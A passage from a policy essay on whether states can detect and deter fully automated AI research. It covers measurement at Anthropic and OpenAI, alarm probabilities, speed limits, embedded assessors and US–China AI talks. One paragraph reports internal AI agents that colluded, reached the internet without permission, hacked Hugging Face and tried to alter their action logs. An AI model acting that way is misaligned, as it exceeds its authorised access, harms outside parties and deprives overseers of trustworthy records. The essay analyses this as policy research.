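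Because Claude both investigated and graded, a consistent mistake in how it judges its own role would distort the whole result. The share of the work also doesn't measure who controls the research, because people might do only 2% of the work and still choose every experiment.

The share also does not measure how fast the research is going. If the AI-led tasks used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up tasks it does not lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

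The share is a poor guide to when full automation will start. If it kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would reach 100% in early 2028. If it kept multiplying as it did between February and August, it would have reached 100% by mid-November 2026. Even at 100%, people would still be supervising, and the last step from AL4 to AL5 might take a week or several years.

OpenAI's measures are less precise. In September it reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Task length is a rough guide to difficulty, but it does not show what share of the research these tasks make up, how often the systems fail at them or who chooses them.

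GPT-6.2 Astra would have the same High classification for self-improvement whether OpenAI used the model as an assistant or had it do most of the company's research. The next level, Critical, is full automation, so an outsider relying on these levels would learn nothing more until OpenAI reached Critical.

Some easily produced measures are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts the quantity of code, not its quality. Companies also ask staff how much AI helps them. In May METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing, as well as earlier METR research which found that people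 answer such questions unreliably.

### How much faster the research goes

METR later tried to measure the speed-up directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or three times as fast would not surprise them.

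The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

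*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of their evidence comes from tasks that have clear answers, unlike deciding what to research next.

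Even with this access, people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own thresholds. The company's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, where AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has, based on METR's estimate (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

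If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI by itself made progress 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has then crossed the threshold if the policy requires a doubling caused mostly by AI, but not if AI has to account for the whole doubling. Both readings of the policy are defensible. Anthropic's engineers were already handing coding work to Claude during 2025, so METR's comparison period includes some AI help, and the true speed-up over purely human research may be larger.

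Anthropic's public and private statements also differed. In its August risk report, the company told the public that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A foreign analyst who had only the public report would not have known how close to 2 the company thought it was.

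Timing matters just as much for deterrence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November. It may have reached its view well before then, but a government relying on the publication would have lost nearly four months, even though Anthropic cooperated.

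### What governments can find out

Readers cannot check most of METR's findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business committee, asked for the full report. Anthropic's Pip White refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking to see the full report in confidence.

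The UK government has its own experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read two passages to members of parliament the next day, and Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces them. The directors wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement. They thought AI's abilities could start to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

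AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes the division of labour in more detail. AI agents write and run code, repair the systems that researchers rely on and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By this account, full automation had not begun. The two jobs left to people mostly involve judgement and conversation inside the company, so satellite images would show no change on the day AI took them over.

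AISI depends on companies' goodwill. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. If companies can refuse access to a friendly government's testers, a hostile government can expect much less access. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, based on a July 2025 workshop, similarly concluded that outsiders know about research automation almost entirely through companies' patchy, voluntary disclosures.

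Outsiders can estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power between uses without the company's help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest starting with these measures. Neither would identify full automation, because a company that no longer needed its researchers might keep them on to check the AI's work or to stop them from joining a competitor. A company might also shift chips from customers to research simply to run bigger experiments.

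More revealing measures, such as how researchers spend their time, what AI agents have permission to do and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, exist only inside the company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think no single measure tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together. Companies could share some of them confidentially with their own government, but that government would have little reason to pass them to a rival threatening sabotage.

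### Crossing a line in small steps

A state can cross a red line by taking steps that are each too small to provoke a response, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. The "fuzzy and continuous" start to automation that Delaney describes would leave plenty of room for this. Such a gradual start also strengthens Abecassis's worry about breakout time, because a laboratory that has already handed nearly all its research to AI has only a short step left, and other states have tolerated all the earlier ones.

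The tactic works because each step is too small to justify sabotage on its own. In the earlier calculation, covert sabotage made sense once a state was more than 10% sure that a project was dangerous. Suppose a laboratory hands over a little more of its research to AI each month, and each handover raises that probability by one percentage point. The state will never act if it judges each step separately. If it adds the steps together, it will act after about ten months, but it will then have to explain to its allies and the rival why this month's step was intolerable when last month's identical one was not.

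In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The second question is more useful to a company than to a foreign government, because a company knows how much control it has given its AI systems and can add safeguards as it gives them more. A foreign government would first have to find out what the configuration is.

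The boundary is also hard to agree on because experts interpret the same facts differently. CSET reports that some see today's use of AI in research as the early stage of a self-improvement loop, while others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Zvi Mowshowitz is firmly in the first group, and writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation from METR's estimate puts full automation less than a year away. Two governments could disagree in the same way, with one seeing an emergency and the other an ordinary improvement in software.

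Governments might not measure automation on the same scale. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published a five-level scale of AI that improves itself (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). Anthropic uses Epoch AI's six levels for individual tasks, and OpenAI has its High and Critical levels for models. Unless governments agreed on one scale, whether one of these or a new one, each side could deny in good faith that it had crossed the other's threshold.

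### Arnold's argument about observation

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that MAIM's supporters rely too heavily on signs that are easy to see. States can watch chips, data centres and computing power, but new algorithms and model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. For example, DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American officials in January 2025, cost much less to develop than leading American models.

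Arnold also doubts that observers could keep up. A laboratory might make a discovery and use it before a rival clearly understood what had happened. The rival would also have to watch many places at once, since at least a dozen American laboratories are developing leading models and some work at several sites. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, although they publish more of their models openly.

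Spying can raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a laboratory's progress can usually also steal its work, and the victim cannot tell which the agent intends. A state might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced than it is.

These problems can lead to false positives and false negatives. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is racing ahead and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, American agencies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. If leaders think missing a real programme would be fatal, they will lean towards acting on weak evidence. Each side knows the other thinks this way, which gives both a reason to strike first.

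Arnold does not reject MAIM, but recommends clearer thresholds and a wider range of measures, some of which companies have since supplied. However, the ones described above all concern American companies. Chinese readers could learn of the 26% figure on the day Anthropic published it, while American analysts could learn nothing comparable from a Chinese laboratory that did not publish its figures. If an American company stopped publishing, that would not be a clear warning either, because Anthropic's redactions show that a company can have commercial reasons for secrecy.

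### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly reliable sign can produce mostly false alarms if the event it indicates is rare. Suppose an agency checks on a rival laboratory every quarter, and each time there is a 2% chance that the laboratory has started fully automated research. If it has, the agency picks up a sign of it, such as an informant's report, 80% of the time. If it has not, something innocent produces the same sign 5% of the time.

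In 1,000 such quarters, the laboratory would have started in 20. The agency would raise the alarm in 16 of those and miss four. In the other 980 quarters it would raise 49 false alarms. Only 16 of its 65 alarms, or about 25%, would be right. In general, if $p$ is the chance that research has started, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$P = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

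A second sign can help a great deal if it is independent, meaning that whatever causes a false alarm in one sign does not make a false alarm in the other more likely. Suppose a sharp rise in the computing power used for research has the same error rates as the informant's report. It would confirm about 13 of the 16 correct alarms but only two or three of the 49 false ones, so an alarm with both signs would be right about 84% of the time.

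| Chance that automation has started | Chance that one sign is right | Chance that two independent signs are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 56% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |

The chances in the first column matter as much as the quality of the intelligence, and they are largely guesswork. An official who agreed with Mowshowitz might put the chance at 10% a quarter, and would trust a single report that a more sceptical colleague would dismiss. The agency would also have several laboratories to watch. If it checked a dozen every quarter, these error rates would give it more than two false alarms a year.

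In the 2% case, one sign would put the chance that automation has started at 25%. That is enough to justify covert sabotage, which required 10% certainty in the earlier example, although three out of four targets would be harmless. A missile strike required 50%, so it would need both signs. If the second sign fails to appear, the chance drops to about 6%, which is too low even for sabotage.

But a state that insists on both signs will miss more real programmes. Each sign appears in 80% of real cases, so both appear in only 64%, and the state would miss 36% of programmes, compared with 20% if it relied on a single sign.

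Independent signs may be hard to find. If a laboratory gives its human researchers many new AI assistants, an informant might mistake this for full automation, and the laboratory would also use more computing power for research. Suppose the second sign appears in half of all false alarms because both signs have the same innocent cause. An alarm based on both signs would then be right only 34% of the time, little better than an alarm based on one.

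Waiting for confirmation also takes time. If the second sign requires another six-week round of intelligence, a rival's software that doubles in efficiency every month will be 2.8 times as efficient by the end of that round. If the agency waits a quarter for its next check, the software will be eight times as efficient. In the loop that takes 2.3 months to reach a hundredfold gain, the rival would reach it before that check. In the 12-month loop, a state that needs nine months to respond would use up all its spare time by waiting a quarter.

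An agency could avoid much of this delay by looking for both signs from the start. But it would then need two separate sources at every laboratory that might automate, probably years before it knew which of them would.

### Whether a vague line can still deter

Some strategists think a threat can work even if nobody can say exactly where the line is. Hendrycks and Khoja argue this using the example of American threats over cyberattacks, and Delaney uses NATO and Russian jets. Under a policy of strategic ambiguity, a state makes clear that it may respond but does not say exactly when, as the United States has long done over a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. A rival that does not know where the line is cannot plan to stop just short of it, which makes salami slicing riskier.

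How well uncertainty about the trigger deters a government depends on how severe the response would be. Suppose a laboratory has automated 20% of its research, and its government believes that a rival will attack when automation reaches some level between 20% and 80%, with every level equally likely. The government gains 1 unit from each further percentage point and would lose 30 units in an attack. At 20%, the next point carries a one-in-60 risk of attack, an expected loss of half a unit, so the government continues. The risk from each further point grows as fewer possible trigger levels remain. At 50% it reaches one in 30, the expected loss equals the gain, and the government stops. If it had known that the rival would attack at 80%, it would have gone almost all the way there.

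The vague line therefore produces some restraint. But half of the possible positions for the line lie between 20% and 50%, so there is an even chance that the rival will attack before the laboratory stops. If the government stood to lose 60 units or more from an attack, it would stop at 20% and the rival would not attack. Ambiguity is thus safest when the threatened response is severe, but MAIM's escalation ladder begins with mild sabotage. If both sides could measure 50%, a precise line there would produce the same restraint without the risk of an accidental attack.

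The comparison with military aircraft also assumes that the defender can see what the rival is doing. NATO can follow a Russian jet on radar, and the pilot knows this. A laboratory that expects to hide its progress has less to fear from either a vague or an exact line. In the example, if its government thought that a rival would notice a crossing only half the time, the expected loss from an attack would fall from 30 units to 15, and it would automate 65% of its research before stopping.

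A company may also misjudge its own position. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it might soon cross its acceleration threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic already had. A company that unknowingly crossed a foreign government's line would have had no chance to hold back, and its own government might treat the resulting sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

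## Whether states can respond faster or research loops can be slowed

A state that is slow to notice automation can still shorten the rest of its response, or try to get its rival to slow down. The middling state in the earlier comparison needed four months to detect a programme, two to assess it, one to decide and two to act. Most ways of shortening those nine months don't require the rival's help, but the one that would save the most time does.

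### Shortening each stage

Standing collection means continuously watching every laboratory that might automate its research, instead of starting when a leader asks. If the middling state's agencies already know which sites a laboratory uses and what chips are there, they need only the last of their three six-week rounds of intelligence, which establishes what the chips are doing. This saves about two and a half months. The state has to pay for the collection years in advance, at perhaps a dozen laboratories, and most of what it collects will never matter.

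AI can speed up the reading, translating and drafting. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security reports that in May the Department of War made agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. But AI saves time only on the work it does. If reading and drafting take up one of the nine months, an AI that did both instantly would still leave the state with eight months of waiting for informants, leaders and saboteurs.

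AI analysis could also weaken the safeguard of requiring two independent signs. If analysts use the same model to interpret both an informant's report and the data on a laboratory's computing power, one mistake in the model could produce both signs. A rival that knew which model they used could plant documents designed to mislead it.

Leaders can decide faster if they agree beforehand what evidence would justify which response. They would still have to judge whether the evidence met the standard, but they would no longer have to argue about whether automated research is a threat at all, the kind of argument that slowed Washington over Syria. Such a rule might cut the decision from a month to a week. The rival doesn't have to agree to the rule, but it won't be deterred unless it knows roughly what the rule is.

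Inspections would save the most time, because they could replace espionage in both detection and assessment. Inspectors might require a laboratory to keep a log of everything its chips do, then rerun randomly chosen pieces of the log on machines that both sides trust. If a share $h$ of the log is false and the inspectors rerun $n$ pieces, the chance that they catch at least one false piece is

$$1 - (1-h)^n.$$

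If 5% of the log is false, inspectors need about 60 reruns for a 95% chance of catching it, and if 1% is false, they need about 300. A successful rerun proves only that the chips did the recorded work, not whether a person or an AI chose the experiment. Reruns also don't cover chips that the laboratory never declared. Inspectors would also have to interview researchers and check who had approved what.

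The table applies these measures to the middling state. The time savings are illustrative, since there is little public evidence on how much any of the measures would save.

| Measure | Stage it shortens | Time before and after | What it needs from the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing collection | Detection | 4 months to 6 weeks | Nothing, but good security can defeat it |
| AI-assisted analysis | Assessment | 2 months to 1 month | Nothing |
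| Decision rules agreed in advance | Decision | 1 month to 1 week | Nothing, but it must know the rule to be deterred |
| Sabotage prepared in advance | Action | 2 months to 1 week | Nothing, but it can change its systems |
| Inspections | Detection and assessment together | 6 months to 1 month | Consent and lasting access |

A state that did everything in the first four rows would respond in just under three months, a third of the original time. That is still two or three weeks too slow for the loop that reaches a hundredfold gain in 2.3 months. If the state could also replace its spies with inspectors, it would respond in about six weeks, which is soon enough. But inspections require the rival's cooperation, so a state needs that cooperation most when the loop is fast.

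The rival could expel the inspectors, but that would itself be a warning. When North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December 2002, the expulsion was public and the reason was easy to guess. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years of warning and still didn't prevent the test, so a clear signal doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

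### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 the United States set up a task force that could in principle speed up several stages of the state's response. President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the task force's name doesn't mean that it deals only with superintelligence.

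Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others. Trump did not mention tracking foreign AI projects or planning a response to them.

The task force's structure looks more promising than its remit. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies that would have to detect a foreign programme, and the group reports directly to Trump and the White House chief of staff, so a warning would pass through few offices. The Pentagon's chief technology officer is also a member. But the Associated Press names no diplomats among the members, and Schub's work on false certainty suggests that leaving diplomats out makes errors more likely. Two months after the announcement, there is no public evidence that the task force has shortened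 any stage of a response.

### The danger of responding too fast

Nuclear strategists have argued for decades about how much time a state can safely cut from a decision. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after satellites and radar indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president might have ten minutes to decide. Critics, including the former US defence secretary William Perry, say this is too little time to catch a false alarm.

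Early-warning systems have given several false alarms. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few, and told his superiors it was a malfunction.

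The Cuban missile crisis shows the difference between a rule agreed in advance and an automatic response. Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot one down without permission from Moscow. Kennedy held off, and Khrushchev gave way the next day. The rule gave Kennedy a prepared option, but it was useful partly because he could ignore it. The Soviet officers' ability to fire without approval almost caused an escalation that neither leader wanted.

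Responding faster makes mistakes more likely because it leaves less time to rule out false alarms. In the earlier example, the intelligence agency checked a laboratory 1,000 times and raised 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Suppose each week of further checking exposes half of the remaining false alarms. A state that attacked automatically after one week would act on about 25 false alarms and 16 correct ones. After six weeks, fewer than one false alarm would remain.

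A fast decision also matters much less against an AI project than against a missile. If a rival's software doubles in efficiency every month, it improves by only about 17% while leaders deliberate for a week. The state can save months by collecting intelligence and preparing sabotage beforehand, so it has little reason to let a machine or a junior officer make the decision.

An accident might also trigger an automatic response meant for an attack. GovAI's September paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues describes a case in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal AI agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete alone. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. If they had broken into a Chinese government network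 instead, Beijing would have had to work out whether the United States had ordered it.

A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, also warns that states could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina says the same about AI malfunctions. The expert thinks a sweeping agreement between the United States and China is unrealistic, and recommends narrower steps such as joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.

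### Proposals to slow the loop

The other approach is to lengthen the warning time. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare for an intelligence explosion before it begins, because progress during it would outpace normal policymaking. Four of their proposals are directly relevant to deterrence.

One proposal is for governments to consider making AI companies report standard measures of automation to the government and to independent auditors. The reports would cover how much of the research AI does and how fast efficiency is improving, in order to detect the start of an intelligence explosion. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to measure. The reporting deadline could be short. Britain's planned cybersecurity law, for example, would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. But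 the reports would go to the company's own government, so they wouldn't by themselves speed up a rival state's response.

They also suggest limiting how fast capabilities can increase, which GovAI's summary of the paper calls a "speed limit". With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, a hundredfold gain in software efficiency takes 2.3 months. If a rule allowed only one doubling every three months, the same gain would take about 20 months. The middling state, which needs nine months to respond, would then have about 11 months to spare, even without improving its intelligence or preparing any sabotage.

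The third proposal is to work with data centre operators and AI companies to build ways to pause particular AI research workloads. This would add a step below sabotage on the escalation ladder, since a worried government could ask its rival to pause an experiment instead of sabotaging it. A host government that had the controls ready could comply within days, but it would also have to prove that the work had stopped and not moved to other chips.

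Finally, the paper calls for countries to clarify how deterrence would apply, which GovAI's summary presents as a way to avoid unexpected escalation. It also suggests war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Neither document specifies where a trigger should fall, and the call for clarity does not amount to a recommendation that governments make threats.

Some of these powers could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except the one it favoured. A foreign rival would similarly fear that the host government would enforce the speed limit on commercial laboratories but exempt a secret military one.

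Another of their recommendations could make deterrence harder. They want some automated research to take place on isolated networks so that AI systems can't escape or be stolen. This would also keep out a foreign state's hackers, whether they wanted to monitor the research or sabotage it. Stuxnet shows that attackers can breach an isolated network, but preparing that operation took two years.

### Why a speed limit needs verification

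A speed limit gives a laboratory a strong reason to cheat. If two companies start level, and one doubles its efficiency every three months while the other secretly doubles its own every month, the Cheating company will be 64 times as efficient as its rival after nine months. GovAI's summary therefore pairs the idea of pacing progress with international agreements and tools to verify them, so that countries could slow down without fear of falling behind.

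The time available for catching a cheat also shrinks as legal progress continues. If a decisive advantage takes $N$ doublings, the limit allows one doubling every $D_L$ months, and a cheat could manage one every $D_C$ months, then a laboratory that obeys for $t$ months and then cheats needs a further

$$B(t) = D_C\left(N - \frac{t}{D_L}\right)$$

months to finish. This is its breakout time. The table assumes that a hundredfold gain is decisive, that the limit is one doubling every three months, and that a cheating laboratory doubles every month.

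| Months of obeying the limit | Gain so far | Gain still needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100-fold | 6.6 months |
| 6 | 4-fold | 25-fold | 4.6 months |
| 12 | 16-fold | 6-fold | 2.6 months |
| 18 | 64-fold | 1.6-fold | 3 weeks |

The middling state, which needs nine months, would be too late in every row. With inspectors but no other preparation, it would need four months and could stop a cheat during the first eight months of the agreement. A fully prepared state that needed six weeks could stop one during about the first 15 months. A speed limit on its own therefore only postpones the problem, although governments could use the extra months to improve their inspections.

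This holds if the danger lies in reaching some absolute level of capability, such as AI that people can't control. But a state that mainly fears domination cares about its rival's lead. If both countries advance at the permitted pace, neither pulls ahead, and a state that cheats always has to gain the full hundredfold lead over a rival that is also improving. Its lead would grow by only two thirds of a doubling each month, so breakout time would stay at about ten months, and even the middling state could respond just in time.

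Ord's paper for Forethought lists two other restrictions that could stop breakout time from shrinking: enforced pauses when AI reaches certain capability levels, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. If both countries had to stop for a year after a fourfold gain, for instance, breakout time would stay at 4.6 months for that year. The pause would need the same inspectors as the speed limit, but checking that a laboratory has stopped training better models is easier than measuring how quickly it is improving them.

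Measurement may be the hardest part of enforcing a speed limit. Even after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR's staff thought Anthropic's speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty had allowed at most twice the old pace, they could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was breaking it. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how to combine gains in efficiency and capability into one measure of software progress, so two hostile governments could disagree indefinitely about how to measure it.

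### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outsiders already work inside two of the leading American companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

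Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require such arrangements at some companies, and point to the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. This could cut months from the US government's detection and assessment. An assessor who works in the building every day might notice within weeks that researchers had stopped choosing the experiments.

China would learn only what the assessors publish. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping competitors, and that reason applies even more strongly to a foreign rival. OpenAI's right to request delays is also a problem for deterrence. A two-month delay would be harmless in most research, but it would use up nearly all the warning time in the loop that reaches a hundredfold gain in 2.3 months.

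However, a rival would only need to know whether the laboratory's research still depends on people, not everything in the full report. Assessors could confirm every fortnight that it does, in one sentence that revealed no algorithms. If they stopped confirming it, the rival would know that something had changed, even if the company forbade the assessors to say what.

This arrangement faces three obstacles. China would have to trust assessors who are mostly American and who rely on the companies for access. The United States would have to accept an arrangement through which China would learn when to consider sabotage. China would also have to place comparable assessors in its own laboratories, because the United States would probably not agree to be the only country under observation. Assessors from a third country might ease the first problem, but the other two depend on whether each government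 values watching its rival more than keeping its own secrets.

### Talks between governments

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but mostly about accidents. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, which left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Officials had already met about AI outside the trade talks, in Geneva in May 2024.

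Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to their statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might matter more if one side ever sabotaged the other's laboratory.

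The next round of the dialogue was due in Shenzhen in November. Bessent expected it to cover shared testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help each side interpret the other's results, but they would measure finished models, not how a laboratory does its research. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

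An incident channel could still help prevent a state from mistaking an accident for an attack. If American AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese network, Washington could call Beijing within hours, and Chinese officials might spend less time wondering whether it was an attack. They would have to believe the explanation, which is one argument for regular contact before a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends such contact. But a government would have no reason to use the channel to announce that it had automated its AI research, because under MAIM that would invite sabotage.

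Such channels can also disappear. The one that began in Geneva did not continue after the American administration changed in January 2025, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. When Asia Society wrote, the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI was a statement made in Lima in 2024, which affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

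Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed something closer to a red line. In a statement on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI which could build itself without human control would be "a dangerous tipping point", and called on nations to agree that people must always retain control over AI systems. He wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which developers would be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. People would also have to be able to tell when an AI was going wrong and step in.

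This line differs from a trigger at full automation, because a laboratory could let AI do all its research and still argue that it was in control as long as its staff could switch the system off. The statement also sets no penalty for crossing the line. Its provisions for checking are more relevant to deterrence. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, and the Institute could in time become a third-country assessor, so that neither superpower would have to accept one from the other. At present, though, it can't insist on seeing even an American company's latest model.

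Burnham hopes to agree the compact during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. If Mowshowitz's extrapolation from METR's estimate is right, AI research will be fully automated by the end of that year.
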